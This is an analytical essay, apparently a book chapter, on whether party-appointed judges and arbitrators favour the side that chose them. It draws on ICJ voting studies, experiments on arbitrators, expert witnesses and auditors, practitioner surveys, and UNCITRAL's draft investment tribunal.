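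In 1927, a committee of the Permanent Court of International Justice, the ICJ's predecessor, acknowledged that national judges could be biased, writing that no influence on people was "more powerful, more pervasive, or more subtle, than the tie of allegiance" to their homeland. *National Judges and Judges Ad Hoc of the International Court of Justice* (Schwebel, 1999) quotes this passage. Schwebel also describes a case he heard as the American judge, in which Nicaragua sued the United States over its support for the contra rebels. He dissented in 1986. Congress had repeatedly found that Nicaragua was arming guerrillas in El Salvador, and even the Democratic majority, which opposed President Reagan's policy, accepted this, but the Court gave it no weight. Schwebel thought his colleagues were perhaps unable to see what such an admission by Reagan's opponents meant in American politics.

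Phillimore hoped a national judge would contribute this kind of knowledge. It also helped Schwebel's own country, and national judges have much less reason to volunteer local knowledge that hurts theirs.

### Ninety percent against fifty

In *Is the International Court of Justice Biased?* (2005), Posner and de Figueiredo tested for favoritism in cases from 1946 to 2004. The counts below come from an earlier draft, *Is the International Court of Justice Politically Biased?* (2004), which covered 56 cases. They counted each judge's vote for the applicant or the respondent separately in each proceeding, and a case could have several proceedings, such as one on jurisdiction and another on the merits.

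The study compared the votes of judges who had a tie to a party with the votes of judges who had none. If every judge is unbiased, a French judge should be no more likely to vote for France than a Japanese judge is. The study didn't try to work out which side deserved to win, because the right legal answer is rarely obvious.

| | Votes for the applicant | Votes for the respondent |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent judges from that state | 15 of 18 (83%) | 34 of 38 (89%) |
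| Judges ad hoc named by that state | 57 of 63 (90%) | 37 of 41 (90%) |
| Judges with no tie to either party | 656 of 1,356 (48%) | 638 of 1,358 (47%) |

Judges with a tie to a party supported it about 90% of the time, while other judges supported any given party slightly less than half the time. The figure for judges with a tie stayed near 90% after adjusting for the habits of individual judges.

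A difference of 40 percentage points is far too large to be due to chance, but Posner and de Figueiredo were cautious about its causes. Judges may find it hard to see a dispute from another country's perspective, even if they mean to be fair. They may fear that an offended government will not support them for another term or give them another job. Governments may also choose people who already have the right attitudes. These explanations correspond roughly to the affiliation effect, the reappointment incentive and the selection effect, and all three produce the same votes. The researchers added that a judge who votes against her own state may be sincere or may only want to look impartial. They also acknowledged that states may settle the easy disputes, leaving the Court with cases where the law is unsettled and judges have more room to follow their sympathies.

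The voting records give little evidence that judges disguise their bias. A respondent can win on a single issue, such as jurisdiction, so a judge who wanted to help it discreetly could side with it on that issue and against it on others. Consistent with this, judges from respondent states favored their own state in 85% of cases but on only 80% of issues. However, judges with no tie to either side showed nearly the same pattern, favoring respondents in about 46% of cases and on 43% of issues, so disguise can explain very little of the gap.

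Smith (2004), in *“Judicial Nationalism” in International Law*, reviewed the votes up to 2000 and concluded that national bias was never as powerful as alarmists claimed and seemed to be breaking down, largely because nationality itself was changing. Later votes don't show this decline. In the 18 cases from 2005 to 2016, judges with a tie to a party voted for it 31 times out of 35, or 89%, while the other judges again divided about evenly.

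Part of the disagreement is over what a high rate means. Suh found in 1969 that national judges supported their governments in 82% of cases, yet he did not think this put the system out of harmony with international justice. His view is defensible if the standard is whether the whole Court reaches fair results, but that doesn't make the individual judges neutral.

### Nationality or appointment

In Posner and de Figueiredo's counts, permanent judges supported their own countries in 49 of 56 votes (88%), and judges ad hoc supported the side that appointed them in 94 of 104 (90%). The gap should be much larger if being chosen for the case were the main cause of favor. Nationality without appointment for the case was apparently enough to produce nearly all of the favor.

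This comparison has limits. With only 56 votes by permanent judges, it could easily miss a real difference of ten percentage points. Suh, however, found that in cases and advisory opinions from 1922 to 1967, judges ad hoc supported their governments about 91% of the time and permanent judges about 70%. Permanent judges also differ among themselves. In the 2004 draft, the British judge voted for Britain in 14 of 15 proceedings, while the American judge voted for the United States in 17 of 21.

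Permanent judges aren't independent of their governments either, since they usually need government support to be nominated and reelected. And when nationality alone brings the rate at which judges vote for their own state close to 90%, being appointed by that state can add at most a few points, even if it would strongly influence someone without that loyalty.

Foreign judges ad hoc are therefore more informative, because they are appointed by a party but don't share its nationality. States have named them since the Court's first contentious case, *Corfu Channel*, in which Albania chose two Czechoslovaks in turn. In *Barcelona Traction* (1970), the Court rejected Belgium's claim against Spain by 15 votes to 1. The dissenter was Willem Riphagen, a Dutchman whom Belgium had appointed. In 1994 the Court decided a territorial dispute between Libya and Chad in Chad's favor by 16 votes to 1. The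 dissenter was José Sette-Camara, a Brazilian whom Libya had appointed.

National allegiance can't explain these two votes. Belgium and Libya may have chosen lawyers who already agreed with them, or the appointment may have swayed the lawyers. Two striking cases don't show how often this happens. A researcher could measure that by separating the foreign judges ad hoc from the nationals and comparing both groups with the permanent judges.

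### Votes against the appointing state

Judges ad hoc voted for the appointing state in 29 of their 33 votes between 2005 and 2016. The exceptions were these:

- In 2008 Gilbert Guillaume, France's appointee, agreed that France had broken a treaty with Djibouti on assistance in criminal matters. He later presided over the arbitration between Croatia and Slovenia.
- In 2009 Bernard Oxman, whom Ukraine had appointed, joined a ruling on the Black Sea boundary that researchers counted as a win for Romania.
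- In 2012 Nicaragua's appointee joined in rejecting its main claims against Colombia.
- In 2013 Yves Daudet, Burkina Faso's appointee, did the same in a frontier dispute with Niger.

Some of these defeats are debatable, because a boundary ruling usually gives each side part of what it asked for. The 2012 judgment, for example, gave Nicaragua a large area of sea.

More importantly, the Court was unanimous all four times. Whenever it divided on the main claims in these years, every judge with a tie to a party voted for that party. The overall figure of 88% for judges ad hoc therefore overstates their willingness to disagree with the appointing state. They voted against it only when all their colleagues did, which is a much easier test than Smit's, that arbitrators should rule as if they were deciding alone.

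A judge may vote for the state that appointed them for reasons unrelated to the appointment. In 2015 the Court rejected Croatia's genocide claim against Serbia by 15 votes to 2. Croatia's ad hoc judge, Budislav Vukas, whom it had also named to the tribunal in its dispute with Slovenia, voted against the rejection. So did Antônio Cançado Trindade, a permanent judge from Brazil with no tie to either country.

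Aharon Barak's votes in *South Africa v. Israel* are harder to classify. Barak, a former president of Israel's Supreme Court, sat as Israel's judge ad hoc when South Africa accused it of genocide in Gaza. On January 26, 2024, the Court ordered six provisional measures, which bind a state while a case continues. Barak voted for two of them, which required Israel to prevent and punish direct and public incitement to genocide and to enable the delivery of humanitarian aid and basic services. Both passed 16 to 1. He opposed the other four, including orders to prevent genocidal acts and to preserve evidence, which passed 15 to 2. In May he also voted against the order on Israel's offensive in Rafah, which passed 13 to 2.

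Julia Sebutinde of Uganda, a permanent judge, was the only judge to vote against all six measures in January. She therefore supported Israel more consistently than Barak, the judge Israel had appointed. A study that recorded one vote per case would not show this, because it would count Barak as a vote for Israel. His two votes for South Africa's requests did not affect the outcome, since 15 other judges supported each measure. The tally also doesn't show why he cast them, which could have been out of conviction or to be credible when he opposed the other four.

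### What one vote is worth

A biased judge matters less on the Court's 15-member bench than on a tribunal of three. Suppose a permanent judge always votes for her own state, which has the weaker case, and each of the other 14 judges independently has a 70% chance of voting for the stronger side. Her vote decides the case only if the others split seven to seven, which happens about 6% of the time. On a three-member tribunal with the same odds, her vote would decide the case whenever the other two disagreed, which would happen 42% of the time.

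When each side has a judge on the bench, the two votes cancel out if each judge supports their own side. In May 2025 the Court voted nine to seven to remove Sudan's genocide case against the United Arab Emirates from its list. Sudan's appointee, Bruno Simma, voted to keep the case, and the Emirates' appointee, Philippe Couvreur, voted to remove it. Without their votes, the Court would still have removed the case, by eight to six.

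Balance between the judges ad hoc matters most in very close cases. In *South West Africa* (1966), the judges split seven to seven over claims by Ethiopia and Liberia against South Africa, and the president's casting vote decided the case for South Africa. Each judge ad hoc had voted for the side that chose him. Without South Africa's judge ad hoc, the applicants would have won that vote by seven to six.

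This assumes that the remaining judges are impartial, but the evidence is mixed. Posner and de Figueiredo found strong evidence that judges favor states about as wealthy as their own, and weaker evidence that they favor states with a similar political system or culture. Neither wealth nor political system had a reliable effect in the votes from 2005 to 2016, though there were far fewer votes in that period. In *Decision Making on the World Court*, Dyevre (2025) used nonunanimous votes up to January 2023 and found that judges divide along much the same lines as their home states do in the UN General Assembly. Judges may share their countries' outlooks without taking instructions from them, but article 31 does not balance those outlooks among the other judges.

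Some scholars now argue that judges ad hoc help the Court to be impartial. Elihu Lauterpacht, whom Bosnia appointed in its genocide case against Yugoslavia, said in 1993 that such a judge should make sure the Court fully considered every reasonable argument for the appointing state, whether or not the Court accepted it. This role is close to that of the "friend" Schneider wanted on an arbitral tribunal, and it doesn't obviously require a vote. The legal scholar M. Kuijer suggested in 1997 that judges ad hoc should lose their votes. The Court would still have someone to explain each state's case, and since the two votes usually cancel out, few results would change. But permanent judges would keep their votes when their own states were parties, so the opposing state would lose the equality that article 31 now gives it.

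## Experiments on arbitrators, expert witnesses and auditors chosen by one side

Unlike voting records, an experiment can separate the selection effect from the affiliation effect. In *Affiliation Bias in Arbitration*, Puig and Strezhnev (2017) gave professional arbitrators an imaginary case and varied at random who had appointed them.

Suppose that 60% of arbitrators would make the loser of a case pay the winner's legal costs. In a real case, the winner's lawyers could have chosen their appointee from that 60%, so the appointee's decision wouldn't show whether being appointed had influenced it. A researcher can avoid this problem by telling a random half of the arbitrators that the winner appointed them. If 80% of that half make the loser pay, the extra 20 percentage points are the affiliation effect. The reappointment incentive plays almost no part, because the party is imaginary and can't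 hire anyone again.

### A survey about costs

Puig and Strezhnev ran their survey in the fall of 2015. They published two papers from it, and the second, Puig and Strezhnev's *The David Effect and ISDS* (2017), contains the text that respondents read. (ISDS stands for investor-state dispute settlement.)

In the main case, which was two or three paragraphs long, an investor with a contract to build infrastructure accused a government of treating it unfairly and expropriating its investment. The tribunal had already decided the case unanimously, and each side had asked that the other pay all the costs. Both sides' lawyers had behaved professionally, so the arbitrator had no misconduct to punish. Some respondents read that the investor had appointed them, some that the government had, and some that the two had done so jointly. The rest read only that they had been appointed to the tribunal,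 as in a blind appointment. The researchers also varied the winner and the wealth of the countries involved, independently of the appointment.

Respondents then decided whether one side should reimburse some or all of the other's expenses, or whether each side should bear its own. They also answered a similar question about a commercial dispute between two companies. Puig and Strezhnev kept the appointing side the same in both cases so that respondents wouldn't notice what the experiment was testing.

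In an experiment with 266 participants, being appointed by one party made respondents roughly 20 percentage points more likely to shift costs to the other party, according to Wolters Kluwer. These costs can be substantial. Puig and Strezhnev cite median legal costs of about $3.1 million for claimants in investment cases, compared with a median award of $10.5 million.

The estimate is not very precise. When Puig and Strezhnev divided the same pool of respondents by the wealth of the parties, their standard errors were about six points. If the estimate for appointment is about as precise, its 95% interval runs from roughly 8 to 32 points. In that case, the effect is unlikely to be due to chance, but it could be less than half the size of the main estimate. Puig and Strezhnev considered the sample too small to compare subgroups reliably, such as arbitrators of different nationalities.

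Each respondent either shifted the costs or didn't, so an average effect of 20 points would arise if the appointment changed the decision of one arbitrator in five and had no influence on the other four. The survey can't identify which arbitrators were swayed, because each of them saw only one version of the appointment. It is evidence that appointment sways some professional arbitrators, but most of them could still be neutral on this question.

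### Who answered

The researchers sent 28,832 emails to addresses published by arbitral institutions, but many of the addresses no longer worked. Of the 628 people who responded, 257 completed the investment case. About 16% of the participants had arbitrated an investment case, and most of the others had arbitrated commercial disputes.

Puig and Strezhnev compared their respondents with the 188 people who sat on ICSID tribunals formed between 2010 and 2015. About 92% of the respondents worked in the private sector, versus 69% of the ICSID arbitrators, and 27% were American, versus 16%. The larger share of Americans could matter in a question about costs, since American lawyers are used to each side paying its own.

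A low response rate doesn't bias the comparison between the groups, because the researchers randomly assigned the appointments among those who answered. The results would be misleading about arbitrators in general only if those who ignored the email react differently to being appointed, which is possible. Arbitrators too busy with cases to fill in a survey may have more practice at resisting bias toward the party that appointed them, or they may get more cases because they favour that party.

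### Objections to the survey

Rogers thinks the result is important because it suggests that appointment alone can influence a decision, even when almost nothing is at stake. But she warns against basing reforms on it. One reason, which she takes from Susan Franck, is that answering a hypothetical question in half an hour is very different from working on a case for two or three years.

That is true, but the effect in a real arbitration could be larger or smaller. Years of evidence and argument might outweigh a slight initial loyalty. On the other hand, only a single phrase told the survey's arbitrators who had appointed them. They earned no fee from the case, never met the party's lawyers and had no hope of further work from them.

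Rogers also objects that an experiment isolates one bias, while real arbitrators have many that may offset each other, such as sympathy for underdogs or worry about how a dissent will affect their careers. Respondents to the survey did show sympathy for underdogs. A winner from the poorer type of country was about 15 percentage points more likely to recover some or all of its costs, and in the commercial case a small local company was about 18 points more likely to do so than a Fortune 500 company. But the researchers varied wealth and appointment independently, so this sympathy was equally common in every appointment group and can't have produced the gap between them. Rogers's objection is stronger for career worries, which an anonymous survey hardly raises.

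She also objects that such research assumes biased arbitrators depart from a single correct result, when the law often allows several. The comparison doesn't depend on that assumption, because if arbitrators given the same case decide it differently according to who appointed them, something irrelevant has affected the decision, even if a good lawyer could defend either answer.

Franck and colleagues suggest that the result may have been confounded because tribunals reliably shift costs in favor of investors who win but not in favor of states that win. Independent random assignment should prevent that, because each appointment group has the same mix of investor and state victories, apart from chance. The difference in cost-shifting could still make the effect stronger in one kind of case than in the other, and a sample of this size would probably not reveal it.

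The choice of question limits the result more seriously. Puig and Strezhnev asked about costs because a case on the merits would have needed an impossibly long text, and because they wanted an issue on which arbitrators have discretion and little precedent to follow. They wanted a decision that could be influenced, and the parties' wealth influenced it almost as much as the appointment did. The 20-point effect can't be assumed to apply when arbitrators decide whether a government broke a treaty.

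The participants also did not deliberate. Suppose the yard has won, and an arbitrator with no link to either company would make the line pay the yard's costs half the time. If appointment makes the yard's appointee 20 percentage points more likely to do so and the line's appointee 20 points less likely, and the three arbitrators vote independently, the yard still recovers its costs in 50% of cases. If appointment affects only the yard's appointee, the figure rises to 60%. So even an effect of this size on individual arbitrators could disappear from the tribunal's decisions, or half of it could remain. Puig and Strezhnev add that group discussion sometimes reinforces members' biases, which this calculation ignores.

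### A case with a clear rule

Franck and colleagues ran their own test a year earlier, in April 2014, at a large arbitration congress in Miami. They handed out questionnaires in the conference hall, gave everyone about 35 minutes to answer, and analyzed the responses of 262 people who had served as arbitrators. This is a better way to get responses than email because the whole audience was in the room.

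One question concerned a contract to extract minerals. In one version, the buyer and seller both believed that the site held gold, when it held almost only fool's gold. In the other, both believed that it held fool's gold, and the seller had sold a gold mine for only $1 million. The claimant, the side that lost out, asked the tribunal to cancel the contract. The questionnaire stated that under the applicable law, a shared mistake about a basic assumption makes a contract voidable. Each participant was told who had appointed them: the claimant, the respondent or an institution. The table shows how many canceled the contract.

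| Appointed by | Gold turned out worthless (buyer claims) | Fool's gold turned out to be gold (seller claims) | Both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimant | 42 of 47 (89%) | 36 of 39 (92%) | 78 of 86 (91%) |
| Respondent | 42 of 44 (95%) | 29 of 36 (81%) | 71 of 80 (89%) |
| Institution | 43 of 45 (96%) | 39 of 46 (85%) | 82 of 91 (90%) |

Overall, the claimant's appointees were two points more favorable to the claimant than the respondent's. The gap was 12 points in the direction expected from affiliation in the seller's version, and six points in the opposite direction in the buyer's version. Neither the overall difference nor the pattern across the two versions was statistically reliable.

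Franck and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove there is no effect. They calculate that a proper test of both factors together would need 1,029 arbitrators, about four times as many as they had. The 95% interval for the overall gap runs from about seven points against the appointing side to 11 points in its favor, so an effect of 20 points on this question is very unlikely, but one of five or ten points could easily have been missed.

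The obvious way to reconcile the two surveys, which Franck and colleagues propose themselves, is that a clear rule leaves an appointment less room to work. Nine arbitrators in ten applied the rule whoever had appointed them. But nobody has varied the clarity of the law and the appointing party within one experiment, and until somebody does, this remains a guess based on two surveys that also differed in other ways. No repetition of either test on a fresh group of arbitrators seems to have appeared by 2026, so the experimental evidence on arbitrators consists of about 500 answers to short written cases, all from 2014 and 2015. (Other experiments ask what the public thinks of tribunals, which is a different question.)

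### Forensic psychologists

Courts have the same worry about expert witnesses, who owe the court an honest opinion but usually work for one side. In the United States, some sexual offenders can be kept in custody after their sentences if they seem likely to offend again, and psychologists testify about the risk. In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013) paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to review the files of the same four offenders. The researchers led some experts to believe they were working for the prosecution and others to believe they were working for the defense. Each expert first met for about 15 minutes with a lawyer who claimed to represent their assigned side.

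The experts scored the offenders on two standard instruments. The Psychopathy Checklist requires judgments about personality, such as how much remorse a person feels, while the Static-99R relies mostly on facts like age and previous convictions. Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores than those who thought they were working for the defense. The gap was wider on the checklist, where it reached 0.85 standard deviations for one of the offenders. If scores follow a bell curve, a gap that size means a randomly chosen prosecution expert would score the offender higher than a randomly chosen defense expert about 73% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

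The experts in this experiment believed that the work was real and took a fee for it, so the objection that the case was hypothetical does not apply. Like party-appointed arbitrators, they faced two opposing sides, had apparently been hired by one of them, and belonged to a profession that demanded objectivity. The gap was wider on the instrument that calls for more judgment, which is consistent with the contrast between the two surveys of arbitrators.

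Expert witnesses are an imperfect comparison for arbitrators, though. The experts had discussed the case with one side's lawyer, which is normal for a witness but forbidden to most arbitrators, so some of the gap may come from what the lawyer conveyed rather than from the hiring alone. An expert also expects the other side to cross-examine him and a court to decide, which might make him feel freer to favor the side that hired him than someone who has to sign the judgment. He also works alone, while an arbitrator must defend his view to two colleagues who have read the same file.

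### Auditors in Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with a high potential to pollute must have a private firm audit their emissions. Each factory used to choose and pay its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year test of an alternative, run with the state's environmental regulator at 473 plants. About half the plants stayed under the old system. For the other half, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Other technicians revisited some of the plants to check the readings, and in the second year the auditors' pay depended partly on accuracy.

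Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates in their smoke, but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. The plants they audited also cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations, presumably because they could no longer count on a clean report.

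The auditor experiment is the only one described here that put anyone's income at stake over a long period, and its results are by far the worst for decision-makers chosen by one side. The auditors were misreporting numbers that a second visit could check, not matters of judgment. In Miami, a weak affiliation without a financial stake had no detectable influence on a clear question, but a strong enough financial interest can evidently lead people to misreport plain facts.

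How far the Gujarat findings apply to arbitrators is debatable. Like the auditors, arbitrators have a formal duty to be honest and a commercial reason to please whoever picks them. But each factory chose the only auditor, and nobody with an opposing interest had a say or a representative. A three-member tribunal also includes the other party's appointee and a presiding arbitrator, which makes a crude falsehood much harder to get away with. The Gujarat arrangement looks more like a sole arbitrator chosen and paid by the defendant.

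The reform combined random assignment, a pooled fee and return visits, so the headline figures don't show how much each contributed. This matters because large arbitral institutions already pool fees. The ICC, for instance, sets the arbitrators' fees and collects an advance from both parties. But each party still chooses an arbitrator, and arbitrators can still hope to be chosen again. Arbitration has no counterpart to the return visits, since nobody rehears a case to find out whether an arbitrator judged it correctly.

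### Blind appointment

*Blind Appointments in Arbitration* (2016), Puig's chapter in a book on blinding in medicine, forensic science and law, calls blind appointment a promising remedy because the parties still help form the tribunal. Puig accepts that it would correct only some of the bias and would be awkward to carry out.

CPR, the institute that opposed partisan arbitrators in the debate over the American ethics code, has put a version into its rules for international cases. Aceris Law's *Screening Arbitrator Appointments* (2017) describes the procedure. Suppose the shipyard and the shipping line adopt it:

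1. CPR discusses with the companies what kind of arbitrator they want and sends them a list of candidates, together with anything the candidates have disclosed that might raise doubts about their neutrality. The names usually come from CPR's own panel, but the companies may propose others.
2. Each company has ten days to rank its three favorites. It may also object to anyone on the list for lack of independence or impartiality.
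3. Each company's first choice is appointed unless an objection to that person succeeds, in which case CPR moves to the next name in the company's order of preference.
4. Neither CPR nor the companies may give any candidate or arbitrator a hint about which side chose whom.

Each company still gets an arbitrator it wanted and can still choose one for his published views, although a shared list narrows the choice. Since the arbitrator doesn't know which company chose him, the procedure should weaken the reappointment incentive as well as the affiliation effect, at least while the case lasts. It also rules out a private interview before the appointment, because that would reveal who was choosing him. An arbitrator in Mikva's position would not have had the meeting at which a government lawyer mentioned the fate of NAFTA.

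Companies may not want to give up the interview, and Aceris Law expected problems with it, as well as with disclosure and challenges. A later challenge is especially hard to reconcile with secrecy, because if the yard openly tries to remove an arbitrator and fails, he can be fairly sure that the line appointed him, and he has a reason to resent the yard. When Aceris Law wrote in October 2017, no reported arbitration had used the procedure. According to Rogers, parties generally avoid blind appointment.

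Even without a challenge, Costa could probably guess who chose her. Suppose the line would rank someone with her narrow reading of bad-weather clauses among its favorites 40% of the time, and the yard only 5% of the time. Once CPR appoints her and she reads the file, she can infer that there is about an 89% chance the line picked her. An arbitrator who has never written on the subject, and whom both companies are equally likely to want, would have only a 50% chance of guessing correctly.

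Blinding therefore works less well for arbitrators whom a party picked because of what they had written than for those whose views gave neither side much reason to prefer them. Puig and Strezhnev's survey can't show how much of the affiliation effect would remain if someone like Costa were appointed blind, because its blind group had no clues about who had appointed them. A researcher could test this by appointing arbitrators blind in a case that plainly suits one side's reading of the law, and asking them afterward who they thought had chosen them.

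## What parties, the public and governments choose

Parties rarely adopt blind appointment, and most people who work in arbitration want each side to keep naming its own arbitrator. People outside the profession are less supportive, and some governments are negotiating treaties that would end the practice in investment cases.

### What users of arbitration want

For its *International Arbitration Survey* (2017), the law firm Berwin Leighton Paisner (BLP) received 151 replies from lawyers in its network of partner firms and from other practitioners and users of arbitration it worked with. About 54% of the respondents sat as arbitrators and 61% had acted as counsel, so some had done both. BLP asked them to rate unilateral appointments from 1 ("very desirable") to 5 ("not very desirable at all"), and 66% chose 1 or 2, while 17% chose 4 or 5.

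Respondents also chose from several suggested reasons for keeping party appointments. 82% agreed that the practice gave a party some control over the tribunal's background and expertise, and 79% that it gave a party greater confidence in the process. Most respondents were lawyers and arbitrators, so the 79% largely reflects professionals' opinions about how clients feel. Only 47% thought the practice made arbitration more legitimate, so many respondents must have thought that reassuring a party was different from making the process worthy of trust.

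Respondents' support for party appointments also came with doubts about the appointees' neutrality. Just over half (52%) accepted the increased risk of partisan arbitrators as a legitimate reason to end the practice. Among respondents who sat as arbitrators, 55% had encountered a party appointee who tried to favor the appointing party, and 70% of those who had acted as counsel believed they had been in such a case. About a fifth of all respondents thought any bias would cancel out if each side had an appointee.

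BLP asked whether arbitrators had ever sat with a partisan colleague, so the 55% does not measure how often this happens. If each arbitrator had sat on 40 tribunals, a partisan colleague on just one tribunal in 50 would produce that figure, but if each had sat on only four, it would take nearly one in five.

Respondents disagreed about what counts as favoritism. Two-thirds gave the worst possible rating to an arbitrator who advocates the appointing party's position in deliberations, and 72% gave it to one who wins concessions for a losing party in return for a unanimous award. But 36% thought it acceptable for an arbitrator to make sure the tribunal understood the appointing party's arguments without doing the same for the other side. Schneider's "friend" has roughly this role, and 72% said parties look for someone who will fill it. Only 9% said parties want an advocate, though 40% said parties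 want someone whose known views favor their arguments.

An older survey found even more support, with 76% of respondents in 2012 preferring each party to choose one arbitrator on a three-member tribunal (Queen Mary, 2013). Wolters Kluwer's *The Call to Remove Unilateral Appointments* breaks this down into 83% of private practitioners, 71% of in-house lawyers and 66% of arbitrators. BLP found the opposite pattern, with 55% of arbitrators calling party appointments "very desirable" but only 33% of those who worked solely as counsel. The questions differed and neither sample was random, so it's unclear which branch of the profession supports the practice most.

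Queen Mary concluded that the arbitration community generally disapproved of proposals to end unilateral appointments. That is probably right, but asking a party about its power to appoint can't show whether it would give up that power if its opponent did too. In a prisoner's dilemma like the one between the shipyard and the shipping line, both companies would tell a researcher they wanted to keep their appointments, even though both would be better off if neither had one.

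BLP's questions about alternatives come closer to testing this. In the most popular alternative, the parties propose names for a shortlist, and the candidates are not told that anyone has proposed them. Both parties rank the list, and the institution appoints the people with the highest combined ranking. Some 62% rated this 1 or 2, and 60% gave the same ratings to a system in which the institution draws up the shortlist and the parties rank and strike names. By contrast, 81% gave a poor rating to letting an institution pick all three arbitrators from its own closed list. Respondents evidently wanted some say, and many could accept sharing it with the opponent. However, they were rating possible replacements, and when BLP asked whether institutions should make every appointment unless the parties agreed otherwise, 69% said no and 22% said yes.

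Distrust of institutions, the objection that Paulsson calls his Kryptonite, is one likely reason. Only 7% of respondents had a lot of confidence that institutions would appoint good three-member tribunals, but only 13% had little or no confidence, and most were somewhere in between. More respondents leaned toward distrust (34%) than toward trust (26%).

### What people choose when they have the option

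Contracts are better evidence of preference than survey answers, because the parties are bound by the result. Under the rules of the London Court of International Arbitration (LCIA), the institution selects all the arbitrators unless the parties agree otherwise. According to a Wolters Kluwer post, the LCIA made 469 appointments in 2016 and selected the arbitrator itself in 197, or 42%. The parties or their arbitrators selected the rest. (The post's own figure of 39% doesn't match its counts.)

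These figures count appointments, and a three-member tribunal has three, so they do not establish the post's inference that parties departed from the default in most cases. If each side named one arbitrator and the LCIA chose the chair in 100 three-member tribunals, and the LCIA chose a sole arbitrator in 45 other cases, it would have selected 145 of 345 arbitrators. That is also 42%, although no party with a three-member tribunal had given up its appointment. The real mix of cases could be quite different. The figures do establish that many parties opted out of institutional appointment for at least some arbitrators.

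There is even less evidence on blind appointment. No cases under CPR's procedure had been reported by late 2017, which fits poorly with the 62% who liked a shortlist that hides who proposed whom. Perhaps lawyers like the idea in the abstract but want to interview the candidate when they have a real dispute. Or perhaps nobody considers it when drafting a contract, and once a dispute arises, one side sees an advantage in refusing.

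### Confidence among outsiders

An award can also affect people who never arbitrate, particularly when a government has to pay it. In *What Is Wrong with Investment Arbitration?*, Marceddu and Ortolani (2020) used experiments to study why the public criticizes investment arbitration, and found that people thought better of a dispute's outcome when the researchers described the procedure as a court.

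This is a reason not to infer public legitimacy from the satisfaction of arbitration's users. It is weaker evidence about party appointment itself, because a court differs from an arbitral tribunal in several ways and the word "court" carries prestige of its own. Grant and Kieff (2022), in *Behavioural Economics and ISDS Reform*, a reply to the study, point out that behavioral economics began as a way to study consumers and their feelings about products. A tribunal, like a product, can be popular without being good.

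Parties and outsiders understandably disagree about party appointment. A company that names an arbitrator has researched that person and knows that someone on the tribunal will probably listen to its arguments. Its confidence comes partly from having had a say. A resident whose taxes will pay for an award had no say. She sees that the foreign investor suing her government chose one arbitrator and that the government, which she may not trust either, chose another, and this worries her.

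Neither kind of confidence measures neutrality. Suppose investors bring 100 evenly balanced claims against states. Before party-appointed tribunals, the two partisans cancel out, a fair chair decides, and investors win 50. Before a permanent court whose judges lean slightly toward governments, investors win 40. The public might well prefer the court, even though it is the more biased body in this example. One could just as easily imagine a fair court that investors distrust because they can't choose its judges. To learn which body is neutral, a researcher would have to examine how each one decides cases.

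In *Appointing Arbitrators*, Grant and Kieff (2022) argue that an institution cannot survive unchanged once distrust of it spreads widely enough, even if the specialists who run it still trust it. They believe the public has turned against investment arbitration in its present form. They also cite the view that the 2013 trade negotiations between the European Union and the United States were a tipping point, after which the EU began to consider an investment court.

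### Treaties without party-appointed arbitrators

Governments can end party appointment in investment cases without investors' agreement, because the treaty between the two states sets the terms on which an investor may sue. The Netherlands proposed this in a draft model treaty in May 2018, Global Arbitration News reported. A model treaty is the text a government brings to negotiations, so it binds nobody until another state accepts it.

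The EU has written a standing tribunal into its trade agreement with Canada, CETA. Three-member divisions, chosen by rotation, would hear cases, and an appellate tribunal could review their decisions. These provisions had still not been ratified in August 2026, according to Mondaq's *Investment Arbitration*, an article arguing against a standing court.

The article's main objection concerns who chooses the judges. The state is normally the respondent in an investment case, so if states select all the judges in advance, the class of parties that usually gets sued controls the selection, and investors have no equivalent role. States also choose the judges of the International Court of Justice, but there both sides of every contested case are states.

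The complaint is serious, but it only accounts for governments' interests as defendants. A government whose companies invest abroad also wants them to win when another state mistreats them, and it can't know which future cases a judge will hear. Choosing judges in advance therefore makes it harder to pick one for a particular dispute, though the bench as a whole could still lean one way.

Other governments want to keep the right to appoint arbitrators. According to Grant and Kieff, China told UNCITRAL that most comparable systems let the disputing parties choose experts they trust, and Russia called the right to appoint a key principle that builds confidence among states and investors. Ecuador and Bahrain, however, worried that arbitrators decide with future appointments in mind.

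### The UNCITRAL talks

These positions meet in UNCITRAL's Working Group III, which has been discussing reform of investment disputes since 2017. In September 2025 it decided to prepare two separate treaties, one for a permanent tribunal and one for a permanent appellate tribunal. UNCITRAL's *Draft statute of a permanent tribunal for international investment disputes* (2025) sets out how the first would work. Square brackets mark figures and wording still open to negotiation:

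1. Each member state may nominate up to [two] candidates, who need not be its own nationals. The member states may also issue an open call for candidates.
2. A committee of [seven] independent experts checks the candidates' qualifications and publishes a list of those it finds suitable.
3. The member states elect judges from the list by secret ballot, with seats divided among regional groups. A winner needs two-thirds of the votes cast.
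4. Judges serve for [nine] years on a salary and cannot be reappointed. Half of the first group, drawn by lot, serve for [six].
5. The tribunal's president and vice-president divide the judges into panels of [three] and assign each new dispute to a panel at random, although they may send similar disputes to the same one.

This would address an affiliation effect quite directly, since neither disputant would choose the judges for their case. It would also largely remove the reappointment incentive, though a judge could still hope for a government post after leaving. Wolters Kluwer's *2025 in Review* reports general support in the talks for long, nonrenewable terms. The draft also takes the opposite approach from article 31 of the International Court of Justice's Statute. If a judge shares the nationality of the state or the investor, the president and vice-president must replace that judge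 or move the case.

The weak point is how the bench is selected. If 60% of its members leaned toward states, a panel of three drawn at random would have a state-leaning majority about 65% of the time. The figure would be 60%, only slightly better, for a party-appointed tribunal whose partisans cancel out and whose chair comes from the same pool. It therefore matters more whether elections by states would produce a more lopsided pool than the present one. Under the draft, the disputing parties can jointly ask for extra panel members from the list of suitable candidates, in circumstances that later regulations would define, but an investor can't name anyone alone.

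Funding could instead tilt a tribunal toward investors. UNCITRAL's *Report of Working Group III (Investor-State Dispute Settlement Reform)* (2026) records that some delegations at the March 2026 session wanted fees from the disputing parties to be the main source of income. A tribunal that depends on fees has some reason to welcome claims, and investors bring nearly all of them. One suggestion was to treat the fees as general income, so that they would never directly pay the judges hearing the case.

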